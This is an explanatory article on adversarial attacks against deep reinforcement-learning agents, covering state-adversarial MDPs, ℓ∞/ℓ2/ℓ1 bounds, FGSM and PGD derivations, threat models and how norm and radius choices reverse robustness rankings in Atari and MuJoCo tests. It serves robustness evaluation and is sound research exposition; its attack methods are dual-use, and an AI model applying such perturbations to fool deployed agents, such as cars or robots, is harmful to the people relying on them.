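# How attack models shape robustness tests of deep reinforcement-learning agents: norm bounds, gradient signs and perceptibility

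## What does it mean to perturb what an agent perceives?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The network acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to collect more reward in future. Researchers have used this method to build programs, called agents, that play video games, control robots and steer simulated cars. An agent acts on input from a camera, a sensor or a screen, and very small, well-chosen changes to that input can ruin its performance. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) reported some of the first such attacks, on agents that played Atari games. Researchers now use the attacks mostly to test robustness, which they measure by how well an agent still performs when attacked in simulation. The result therefore depends on the attack as well as on the agent.

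### The agent and its task

Atari's table-tennis game Pong illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the first player to reach 21 points wins. The *state* is everything that determines what can happen next: the positions of the paddles, the position and velocity of the ball, and the score. The *observation* is what the agent receives, typically the last few screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. Papers on attacks usually write s for both and treat the unperturbed image as the state. An *action* moves the paddle up or down. The *reward* is +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole game, or *episode*, and in Pong it runs from −21 to +21. Theorists often discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is a number just under 1.

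A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in state s. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. When the ball is about to arrive at the bottom of the screen, "down" has a much higher Q-value than "up", because the choice can decide who wins the point.

Three training algorithms recur in the literature:

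- DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate the Q-value of every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the action probabilities directly, in small steps, using only experience from the current policy.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their Q-values, and it can learn from old experience as well as new.

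### Adding an attacker

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, put an attacker into this model and called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. In the version that Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use, each step runs as follows:

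1. The environment is in the true state s.
2. The attacker replaces s by h(s), which must lie within a ball of radius ε around s.
3. The agent receives h(s) and draws its action from π(·|h(s)).
4. The environment works out the reward and the next state from that action and the true s.

At the next step the attacker starts again from the new true state. The earlier altered pixels don't carry over, though they may have changed that state by changing the agent's action. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car whose satellite positioning is slightly off. The car plans a sensible route from where it seems to be and drives into a wall, although the wall and the steering are unchanged. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) attributes any loss to the agent choosing a poor action, since the dynamics and rewards stay the same.

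Two older models are similar but do not fit this kind of attack. A partially observable Markov decision process also hides the true state from the agent, but the noise has fixed probabilities that were not chosen to cause harm. The agent does see the true state in a robust Markov decision process, where the physics changes instead, for instance the mass or length of a robot's limb.

The SA-MDP makes its own simplifying assumptions: Zhang and colleagues assume that h depends only on the current state and does not change over time. Most later work also assumes an agent without memory. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) argues that this can underestimate how well an agent can defend itself, because an agent that conditions on past observations can detect patterns in the falsified ones. In Pong, for example, the ball does not jump across the screen between frames, so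 an agent that remembers earlier frames could notice a false observation in which it does.

A high score without an attack does not guarantee a high score under one. Zhang and colleagues show this with a toy environment of three states. The policy that is optimal without an attack earns no reward once an attacker swaps how the states appear to the agent, because it then takes the wrong action in every state. A policy that acts at random still earns some reward because it ignores its input.

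### How this differs from fooling an image classifier

The methods came from image classification, where the attacker alters a photograph, the label flips or it does not, and the result has no bearing on the next photograph. An agent's mistake, however, affects what happens next. A paddle that moves the wrong way is in the wrong place when the ball arrives, even if the attacker has stopped by then.

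Andam and colleagues prove a bound that gives an idea of how far this can go. Suppose the strongest attacker shifts the agent's action probabilities by δ on average (δ is the total variation distance, the most by which the probability of any set of actions changes). The loss of discounted return is then at most

2 · R_max · δ / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the size of the largest reward. For a single decision with nothing after it, the matching limit is 2 · R_max · δ. With γ = 0.99 the limit for the sequence is 10,000 times higher. One factor of 1/(1 − γ), here 100, reflects how long the agent goes on taking altered decisions; the other reflects how long each of them goes on affecting the states that follow. This is a ceiling and usually a very loose one, but no such multiplication occurs in classification.

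Many wrong actions, however, do no harm. In Pong, for example, it hardly matters where the paddle goes while the ball is travelling away. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, point out that a perturbation at one step affects the future only if it changes the decision at that step, and even a changed decision may be harmless. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, gauge how much the choice of action matters in a state by the difference between its best and worst Q-values.

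Their results on Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, show that an attack can change more of an agent's actions yet reduce its return less. The agent had a defence that tries to clean up its input. Rotating each frame by one degree changed 26.9% of its actions and left it with a return of 27.2, while false frames from an image generator changed only 22.8% of its actions but left it with 21.8. Counting changed actions, as one would for a classifier, would wrongly rank the rotation as the stronger attack. The return is what matters, and an attacker who plans over the whole episode (the "optimal adversary" of the theory) tries to reduce it directly.

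### How large is a perturbation?

Defining the ball of radius ε requires a measure of distance, and researchers mostly use one of three norms. If an attacker changes a three-pixel image from (100, 150, 200) to (103, 146, 200), with brightness on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the changes are +3, −4 and 0.

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change: 4.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(3² + 4² + 0²) = 5.
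- The ℓ1 norm is the total change, 3 + 4 + 0 = 7.

The norms disagree about which perturbations are small:

| Change to the three pixels | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+3, −4, 0) | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| (+4, −4, +4) | 4 | 6.9 | 12 |
| (0, 0, +7) | 7 | 7 | 7 |

An ℓ∞ limit of 4 allows the first two rows but not the third, while an ℓ1 limit of 7 allows the first and third but not the second. In general, an ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel a little, while an ℓ1 limit lets the attacker concentrate the whole change in one spot. The difference between the norms grows with the size of the image. On a frame of 84 by 84 pixels, changing every pixel by ε gives an ℓ∞ norm of ε, an ℓ2 norm of 84ε and an ℓ1 norm of 7,056ε, so a radius can't be interpreted without knowing the norm.

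The value of ε also means little without the scale. Work on images often gives ε in units of 1/255, which is one brightness level. Sun and colleagues, for example, run the older attacks at 1/255 and 15/255. Agents that control simulated robots instead receive lists of joint angles and speeds. For these agents, Andam and colleagues follow earlier work in using 0.15 for one robot and 0.05 for another. A change of 0.05 in a joint reading can't be called smaller than a change of 15/255 in a pixel, because the two are measured on different scales.

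### The five parts of a threat model

A norm and a radius settle only part of what an attacker may do. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which deals with agents that plan using learned models of their surroundings, calls an attack claim "meaningful only under an explicit threat model". Authors divide up the threat model differently. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the attacker's objective, knowledge and capabilities, and Schott and colleagues add the way the attacker computes the perturbation. For comparing tests, five parts are enough:

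- Allowed set: which altered observations the attacker may send. Usually this is a norm and a radius, but it could also be, say, all small rotations of the image.
- Search method: how the attacker looks for a harmful observation within that set. Some attacks solve a fresh optimisation problem for each frame, with one gradient step or with thousands. Others train a second network in advance to produce the perturbations.
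- Objective: what the attacker is trying to bring about. It may be any change in the current action, one particular action, the lowest possible return, or a specific event such as a crash.
- Access: what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the agent's network and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker sees only the agent's behaviour, and may train a substitute agent to attack in its place.
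- Timing: at which steps the attacker acts, and how quickly the perturbation must be ready.

Published tests often leave the last two implicit. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) states that the usual strong attacker has access to the agent's perception system, its architecture and its training details, and can alter observations in real time using expensive computations. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) also assumes white-box access, but it requires the attack to keep up with the game and doesn't allow the attacker to reset the environment or return to an earlier state.

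A complete description of an attack on a Pong agent might specify an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, ten gradient steps per frame, the aim of changing the current action, full access to the network, and perturbation of every frame. The gradient steps are the search method. The other four parts determine how much damage the best possible attacker could do, while the search determines how close the test comes to finding that attack, so a weak search makes any agent look robust.

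### Measuring the damage

The most direct measure is the *attacked return*, the average return over many episodes with the attack running. In Pong, an attack by Sun and colleagues cut an undefended DQN agent's return from 21, the highest possible score, to −21, the lowest. When several attacks are available, the lowest result is the one to quote. Andam and colleagues tested agents for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, against 2,328 attacker configurations each, from three families of attack. Without an attacker, an agent trained with WocaR-RL scored 5,666, and one trained with a rival method, Radial, scored 4,054. Under attack, the WocaR-RL agent fell to 401 against one family and to −89 against another, while the Radial agent never scored below 4,028.

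Raw returns do not compare across games, since a bad score in one may be a good one in another. Korkmaz therefore uses the *normalised impact*, the drop from the clean score divided by the largest possible drop:

impact = (clean score − attacked score) / (clean score − minimum score)

Impact runs from 0, meaning no loss, to 1, meaning the largest possible loss. A Pong agent that scores 21 when left alone and −20.8 under attack has an impact of 41.8 / 42, or 0.995. The measure stops being informative near 1, which makes Pong a poor game for ranking attacks, though it is a good one for explaining them. Korkmaz tried seven ways of altering the image in Pong, from an optimised attack to plain blurring, and every one had an impact between 0.96 and 1.

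The *action deviation rate* is the share of steps at which the agent's action on the altered observation differs from its action on the true one. Sun and colleagues count a high rate as a sign of an effective attack. *PGN* (2023) uses an "action consistency ratio", which is nearly the complement of this rate, but aims to change the agent's actions as seldom as possible, because a bystander who keeps seeing the paddle move away from the ball will suspect tampering. On Freeway, the deviation rate did not track the loss of return.

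All of these describe a single radius. To cover a range, one can plot return against ε and take the area under the curve. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) do this for radii from 0 to 0.05 in *RoAd-RL*, a software library for such tests. They divide the area by the one an unattacked agent would have, so a value of 1 means no loss over the range. Their PPO agent for LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack. They warn against reading this as robustness, because the agent played poorly to begin with and small disturbances sometimes improved its play by accident.

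Curves with different shapes can also have the same area. If one agent's return stays at 200 up to a radius of 0.025 and then falls steadily to 0 at 0.05, while another's falls steadily from 200 to 100 over the whole range, both have a normalised area of 0.75. But the first agent does better at 0.025, where the second has lost a quarter of its return, and worse at 0.05, where the second still has half.

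## What is a sign-only attack, and what does it ignore?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest widely used way to compute a perturbation. It works out whether raising or lowering each input would do harm, then moves every input by the same amount in its harmful direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it for image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* applied it to Atari agents three years later. It remains in routine use and is one of three gradient attacks built into the library that Mohan and colleagues released in 2026.

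### Deriving the step

The attacker starts with a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. The gradient g of this loss has one component per input, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that input rises. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains the network, computes all the components in one backward pass. For a small perturbation η,

loss(s + η) ≈ loss(s) + g·η

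where g·η = g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … and so on over all the inputs. The approximation treats the loss as a flat slope around the current observation. The attacker then makes g·η as large as the norm bound allows:

- Under an ℓ∞ bound of ε, every input has its own allowance. The best choice is +ε where the gradient is positive and −ε where it is negative, so η = ε · sign(g). This is FGSM.
- Under an ℓ2 bound of r, the inputs share one allowance. For two vectors of given lengths, the product g·η is largest when they point the same way, so the best perturbation is the gradient rescaled to length r: η = r · g / ‖g‖₂.
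- Under an ℓ1 bound of r, a unit of change costs the same wherever the attacker spends it. The whole allowance therefore goes to the input with the largest gradient.

Papers often call the ℓ2 version the fast gradient method (FGM). *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* calls all three versions FGSM, although only the ℓ∞ version changes every input by the same amount.

A fair comparison between norms needs matching radii. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* takes a perturbation that changes all d inputs by ε and uses its size in each norm, which is ε under ℓ∞, ε√d under ℓ2 and εd under ℓ1. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) use the same scaling in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* because it keeps the ratio of image to noise constant on average. In a Pong illustration in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement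 Learning*, Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) use a radius of 0.03 under ℓ∞ and 2.4 under ℓ2. These are close to matching, since the ℓ2 equivalent of 0.03 on a single frame of 84 by 84 pixels is 2.52.

Suppose an agent has four inputs, the gradient is g = (3, 0.5, −0.1, 0), and ε is 0.1. The matched radii are then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

| Norm | Radius | Best perturbation | Linear gain g·η |
|---|---|---|---|
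| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0) | 0.36 |
| ℓ2 | 0.2 | (0.197, 0.033, −0.007, 0) | 0.61 |
| ℓ1 | 0.4 | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 1.20 |

Each gain is the radius times a norm of the gradient, a result Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove in general. For an ℓ∞ attack, the gain is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute components (0.1 × 3.6). For an ℓ2 attack it is r times the gradient's length (0.2 × 3.04), and for an ℓ1 attack it is r times the largest absolute component (0.4 × 3).

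The order of the gains follows partly from how the limits were matched. Any perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 is also within the ℓ2 limit of 0.2, and any perturbation within the ℓ2 limit is also within the ℓ1 limit of 0.4, so each successive limit gives the attacker more perturbations to choose from. If all the components of g had the same size, the three gains would be equal. Here they differ more than threefold because one input matters far more than the rest.

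The table also leaves out the limits on pixel values. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and the first one is already at 0.8, it can rise by only 0.2. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) derives the best ℓ1 step under these limits, which is to push the most influential input to its limit, then the next, until the allowance runs out. Here the second input receives the remaining 0.2, and the gain drops from 1.20 to 0.70. The ℓ1 attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* works the same way. Its agents see four frames of 84 by 84 pixels at once, so even at ε = 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, the attacker can turn 28 black pixels white. In one Pong example, the best perturbation was a false ball below the real one.

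### What the sign discards

Taking the sign of the gradient keeps the direction in which to move each input but discards how much that input matters. In the example, the first input supplies 0.30 of the total gain of 0.36 and the third supplies 0.01, yet both move by 0.1. The fourth doesn't move only because its gradient is exactly zero. With a gradient of 0.001, it would also move by 0.1, adding 0.0001 to the gain and raising the total change from 0.3 to 0.4. On a Pong frame, a background pixel with a tiny gradient changes as much as a pixel of the ball, so the attack adds faint noise over the whole screen.

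Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, express the distortion as an angle θ between the sign step and the gradient:

cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√k · ‖g‖₂)

where k is the number of components that are not zero. For the example this is 3.6 / (√3 × 3.04) = 0.68, an angle of about 47 degrees. A step of the same length along the gradient itself would gain 0.53 instead of 0.36, though it would move the first input by 0.17 and so break the ℓ∞ limit. The angle vanishes when all the components have the same size. At the other extreme, if one pixel dominates an 84-by-84 frame and the others have tiny gradients, cos θ approaches 1/84 and the step is almost at right angles to the gradient.

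The distortion makes attacks less effective in some settings. Cheng and colleagues attacked image classifiers with perturbations computed on other classifiers, and replacing the sign with a rescaled gradient improved the results by up to 27.5%. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists several later attacks that drop the sign for the same reason.

Some of an agent's inputs can matter much more than others. In *Beyond L_∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) tested a PPO agent for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by adding a constant to one of its 11 inputs at a time. Without noise, the agent's return was 3,548. Adding 0.4 to the torso's angle gave a return of 3,584, while adding 0.4 to the torso's speed of rotation cut it to 415. A sign-only attack with a radius of 0.4 would still move both inputs by 0.4.

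Experiments on image classifiers suggest that a sign-only attack gets most of its effect from a minority of the inputs. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) set the correct sign only for the 30% of inputs with the largest gradients and chose the other signs at random. The classifiers still got about 70% of the images wrong. In a similar test on 1,000 photographs, *Prior Convictions* (2018) reports that correct signs on 20% of the inputs fooled the classifier more than 60% of the time. The random signs add little because about half are right by chance and the wrong ones tend to cancel them out.

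The ℓ∞ bound limits each input separately, so a sign-only attack can change unimportant inputs without reducing how much it can change important ones. Those changes become wasteful when the size of a perturbation is measured differently, such as by Euclidean length or by what a person would notice.

### The case for FGSM

FGSM is an optimal attack on a linear loss under an ℓ∞ bound. It is also optimal for logistic regression, whose loss depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. FGSM with ε = 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%.

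Tiny changes have such large effects because they add up across the inputs. If the gradient components have an average size m over n inputs, the linear gain is ε·m·n. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this by showing that networks with more inputs usually start training with smaller weights, which reduces the growth to the square root of n.

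Random noise of the same size does not add up in this way. If all gradient components are equal in size, FGSM gains ε·m·1,764 on a frame of 42 by 42 pixels, while random changes of ±ε typically shift the loss by only ε·m·42 and are as likely to lower it as to raise it. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) used frames of that size and found FGSM "orders of magnitude more effective than random noise" against a game-playing agent. This difference matters for testing tools that treat the two alike. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) classes random noise as a special type of adversarial attack because both expose sensitivity to particular inputs. The definition is reasonable, but an agent that withstands random noise at some radius may still fail against FGSM at a much smaller one.

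Deep networks are not linear, but *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* justifies treating them as linear by noting that they often consist of linear pieces that are "surprisingly large". *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this idea on image classifiers and found the opposite. The original image and its FGSM version lay on different linear pieces, and the network bent more often along the FGSM direction than along a random one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, however, found that predictions from the gradient alone closely matched the measured vulnerability. These findings are compatible because a network can bend slightly many times along a path without its overall slope changing much. But the 2019 result weakens the argument that FGSM must be near the optimum because the network is nearly linear.

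Under an ℓ∞ bound, an attack loses little by using only the sign of the gradient. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared seven-step attacks on an image classifier trained for robustness. Using the sign at each step gave a stronger attack than using the raw gradient, reducing accuracy to 43.2% rather than 44.5%. By the last step, the sign attack had pushed 87% of the pixels to the edge of the allowed range, against 59% for the raw gradient. A corrected raw-gradient method, which tracks how far each pixel would have moved without the limit, reduced accuracy to 42.9%. Discarding the magnitudes therefore weakened the attack by about 0.3 percentage points in this case.

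The other argument for FGSM is speed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM's designers wanted a fast method rather than an optimal one. According to Schott and colleagues, FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, while AutoAttack, a set of attacks that researchers use to test classifiers thoroughly, needs roughly 1,000 to 10,000 passes or more. Attacking an agent repeats this computation at every attacked frame. Over 1,000 frames, FGSM needs 1,000 backward passes, while an attack that uses 10,000 passes per frame needs ten million.

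### From classifiers to agents

A classifier's loss compares its output with the correct label, but nobody has marked the correct move for each frame of Pong. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* uses the agent's own preferred action, a*, as the label, on the assumption that a trained agent usually chooses well. The loss is then

J = −log π(a*|s)

and raising it makes the preferred action less likely. Inkawhich and colleagues make the same assumption. Where it fails, so may the attack: if the agent was about to make a mistake, FGSM pushes it away from the mistake and may raise its return.

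PPO agents output probabilities, so the formula applies directly, while a DQN agent in effect gives the action with the highest Q-value a probability of 1 and the others 0. A slight change to the image almost never alters this choice, so the loss stays at zero and its gradient is also zero for almost every input. FGSM would have no direction in which to change the image.

To get around this, the attacker converts the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax:

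p(a) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b))

where b runs over all the actions. Suppose the Q-values in Pong are 0.6 for "down", 0.5 for "stay" and 0.2 for "up". The softmax gives probabilities of 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26. These change smoothly with the image, and the gradient of the loss works out as

g = 0.35 · ∇Q(stay) + 0.26 · ∇Q(up) − 0.61 · ∇Q(down)

where ∇Q is the gradient of each Q-value with respect to the image. The attack thus lowers the value of the preferred action and raises the others, in proportion to their probabilities. The softmax is only part of the attacker's calculation and does not change how the agent acts.

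The conversion depends on the scale of the Q-values, which is arbitrary because it doesn't affect which action the agent chooses. If all the Q-values were 100 times larger, the agent would choose exactly as before, but "stay" would receive almost all of the positive weight and "up" almost none, so FGSM could produce a different perturbation.

Agents that control robots need another approach because they output quantities such as forces on the joints. Comparing such an output with itself gives a loss of zero and, for the usual squared error, a zero gradient. Inkawhich and colleagues had this problem with networks that predict numbers and solved it by adding a small constant to the output before using it as the label. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids labels. Its one-step attack on a SAC agent uses the agent's Q-value network, or critic. The attacker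 computes how the critic's estimate depends on the action and how the action depends on the observation, then combines the two into a gradient with respect to the observation.

### Four restrictions in one test

An "FGSM evaluation" usually combines four restrictions: the ℓ∞ bound, the single step, the loss and the lack of planning. An agent may pass the test because of any of them. A learned adversary with an ℓ2 bound changes all four at once, so if it defeats the same agent, nobody can tell which change mattered. A more informative test changes one restriction and keeps the other three.

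The sign follows from the ℓ∞ bound. An ℓ2 or ℓ1 bound gives the other two steps derived above, which take the same amount of computation. You can't always tell the bound from an attack's name. The library by Mohan and colleagues uses ℓ∞ for agents that choose from a list of actions and ℓ2 for agents with continuous actions, so two agents in the same benchmark can face differently shaped sets of allowed perturbations.

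FGSM computes the gradient at the true observation and uses it for a single step of size ε. If the gradient changes along the way, FGSM may miss a much more harmful observation within the same bound. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for one by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient after each.

The loss defines what counts as success. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, object that making the best action less likely does not necessarily make the worst one more likely. In the Pong example, an attack might change the probabilities of "down", "stay" and "up" from 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26 to 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. The agent's choice has changed, but "up", the worst action, is now slightly less likely. Pattanaik and colleagues instead target the action with the lowest Q-value and change the observation to make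 that action more likely. Their attack uses an ℓ2 bound, so a direct comparison with FGSM would change two restrictions at once.

An attack that lowers a Q-value can fail to plan ahead, even though the Q-value covers the rest of the episode. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, the critic learns from unperturbed observations and the attack chooses each perturbation on its own, so the attack is myopic. An attacker who plans might accept a harmless-looking move now because it brings the agent to a state where the next perturbation will do more damage.

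## How does the choice of norm and radius change the result?

The first experiments on attacked agents already varied both the norm and the radius. In 2017, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* compared three versions of FGSM, one for each norm, giving the attacker full access to the agents' networks. The agents played the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and had learned with DQN, TRPO (trust region policy optimisation, a forerunner of PPO) or A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic, in which several copies of the agent learn in parallel). For each game and algorithm, the researchers trained five agents from different random starting weights and kept up to three of the best. Each reported return is an average over ten games.

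In many cases, an ℓ∞ radius ε of 0.001, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, cut the return by half or more. The ℓ1 attack did the most damage at the same ε, but this ranking of the norms is harder to interpret than the drop in return. DQN agents were more fragile than the others, especially under ℓ∞ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Perturbations computed on a different agent also worked, though less well. Averages over ten games are noisy, so small gaps between the curves mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a halving that recurs across games and algorithms.

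### Why the ℓ1 attack had an advantage

The agents' four frames of 84 by 84 pixels contain 28,224 values. At the same ε, the matching described earlier therefore gives the ℓ2 attacker a radius of ε√28,224 = 168ε and the ℓ1 attacker a radius of 28,224ε. For ε = 0.001, the limits were as follows:

| Norm | Radius | Most concentrated change allowed |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.001 | every value by a quarter of a grey level |
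| ℓ2 | 0.168 | one value by 43 grey levels |
| ℓ1 | 28.2 | 28 values from black to white |

These limits are nested, as in the earlier example with four inputs. If none of the d values changes by more than ε, the squared changes add up to at most dε², so the Euclidean length of the change is at most ε√d. The total absolute change is at most √d times the Euclidean length, so it is at most εd. With a perfect search, the ℓ1 attack would therefore be at least as strong as the other two against any agent.

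The ℓ1 attack worked, which was informative because FGSM is an imperfect search and could have failed. The ℓ1 version pushes pixels all the way to black or white, and a linear approximation is least reliable over such large changes.

The ranking would reverse under another reasonable convention, in which all three attackers have a radius of 0.001 in their own norm. The ℓ1 ball would then lie inside the ℓ2 ball, and the ℓ2 ball inside the ℓ∞ ball. The ℓ1 attacker could change one pixel by 0.001 only if it left every other pixel unchanged. The matched radii also depend on how many frames the agent receives at once. Zhang and colleagues gave their Atari agents one frame at a time instead of four, which would reduce the ℓ1 limit for the same ε from 28.2 to 7.1. The result that ℓ1 attacks do the most damage therefore depends partly on how the radii are converted between norms.

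### Changes smaller than one grey level

An ordinary image file stores each pixel's brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, which takes 8 bits. On a scale from 0 to 1, one level is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so rounding removes a change of 0.001. If a pixel starts at level 100, the attack moves it to 100.255 or 99.745, and both round back to 100.

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* shows how small the perturbation is by pointing out that the altered and original frames are identical once converted to 8 bits. The perturbation therefore can't pass through an 8-bit image file, camera or screen. This limits the attack to someone who can change the numbers inside the agent's software, after it has digitised, shrunk and rescaled the image and before the network receives it. An attacker with that access could also replace the whole image.

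Some software drops the fraction during the conversion instead of rounding, which turns 99.745 into 99. Every small decrease would then become a full grey level, and small increases would disappear.

Rounding affects perturbations differently across the three norms. At ε = 0.001, it removes the ℓ∞ perturbation but leaves an ℓ1 perturbation of 28 white pixels unchanged.

Later work on Atari mostly uses an ℓ∞ radius of at least one 8-bit pixel level (1/255), and ordinary DQN agents still fail. When Zhang and colleagues attacked their DQN agents at 1/255 with ten steps of PGD, the average return fell from 21 to −21 in Pong and from 34 to 0 in Freeway. The fragility found in 2017 therefore doesn't depend on changes too small for an 8-bit image to represent, at least for DQN.

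### A false ball in Pong

In Pong, the ℓ1 attack drew a false ball. The DQN agent would have made a good move on the original frame, but with the false ball added, it missed the real one and lost the point.

A radius of 28.2 is enough to add seven white pixels to each of the four frames. If the real ball covers no more than seven pixels per frame, the attacker could instead erase it from all four, and an agent without memory could not tell where the ball was.

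These failures reveal less about the agent than a failure on a frame that looks unchanged. A person who saw only the altered frames might also follow the false ball, and could not aim at an erased one. A norm measures how much the pixel values change, not what the image shows, so the best move on the altered frame may differ from the best move on the original. The ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 0.001 cannot draw or erase a ball. At the same nominal ε, the ℓ∞ attack therefore tests whether the agent ignores invisible noise, while the ℓ1 attack may give it false information about the game. The 2017 paper suggests the ℓ1 version only for cases where the change doesn't have to be imperceptible.

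### How a larger radius can reverse the verdict

Even with the norm fixed, the radius can decide which agent looks more robust. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested three agents on the running robot HalfCheetah at several ℓ∞ radii. The first used ordinary PPO. The second used SA-PPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, which adds a penalty during training when a perturbation could change the agent's action. The third used Radial-PPO, which trains on a worst-case estimate of the usual loss. The attack searched for the observation that would change the agent's action most.

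| Agent | No attack | ε = 0.0375 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,566 | 5,518 | 5,179 | 1,484 |
| SA-PPO | 4,175 | 4,169 | 4,179 | 4,173 |
| Radial-PPO | 4,724 | 4,630 | 4,480 | 4,009 |

The ordinary agent scores highest at a radius of 0.075, but at 0.15 it loses almost three quarters of its return and scores lowest. Testing only at 0.075 would therefore suggest that robust training isn't worth the effort.

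The radius can also change how robustly trained agents rank. In the game RoadRunner, SA-DQN scored 44,300 at a radius of 1/255, while an A3C agent trained with Radial scored 31,960. At 5/255, SA-DQN fell to 3,350, but the A3C agent still scored 31,545. Both had trained against perturbations of 1/255, the smaller radius.

An ordinary A3C agent kept a perfect score of 21 in Pong at radii of 1/255 and 3/255, but dropped to −17.9 at 5/255. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two reasons why it withstood the smaller radii when an ordinary DQN agent did not. Its network had max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small patch, so many slight changes have no effect. A3C training also involves more randomness, which may have taught the agent to recover from an occasional wrong move. If the max-pooling explanation is right, part of the difference between the algorithms' results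 comes from the networks rather than the algorithms.

An agent's return under the best possible attack cannot rise as ε grows, because a larger ball around an observation contains every smaller one. A clear rise therefore suggests that the attack is missing more harmful perturbations. For example, the Radial agent for Freeway scored 33.2 without an attack and 33.4 under attack at ε = 3/255. This rise is small enough to be chance, but Oikarinen and colleagues saw the same pattern in several games. They explain that their PGD attack only tries to change the agent's action, and the new action is sometimes better.

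A return that stays high at every tested radius is also limited evidence of robustness. Sun and colleagues note that the best defences built on diffusion models, a type of image generator, withstand norm-bounded attacks even when ε is large. Increasing ε further may therefore reveal little about how agents with these defences respond to other kinds of change.

### What a radius means for a robot

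Most tests on robots use a physics simulator called MuJoCo. Andam and colleagues adopted the customary ℓ∞ radii from earlier work, which are 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.075 for the one-legged Hopper and 0.05 for the two-legged Walker2d.

Zhang and colleagues apply the radius to normalised readings, so it isn't measured in units of angle or speed. In part of their work, they scale each reading by its standard deviation, which measures its typical spread during unattacked runs of an ordinary agent. Suppose a knee angle has a standard deviation of 0.4 radians and the knee's speed has one of 4 radians per second. A radius of 0.075 then allows a change of 0.03 radians (about 1.7 degrees) in the angle and 0.3 radians per second in the speed. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) also normalises the readings in its tests on simpler control tasks, so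 that differences in units don't distort the comparison.

Normalisation makes a single ε usable, but the result still depends on which agent's runs supplied the standard deviations, because the same ε allows different physical changes when each agent has its own scale. A reading's standard deviation also doesn't show how much the reading matters for control. In the Hopper test by Chen, Liu and Katz, the same offset was harmless when applied to the torso's angle but disastrous when applied to its speed of rotation.

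For some tasks the usual radius is very large. Zhang and colleagues used 1.5 standard deviations for Reacher, a robot arm that moves its tip to a target. If a reading follows a bell curve, about 87% of its values lie within that distance of the average, so the attacker can make an average reading look like most others.

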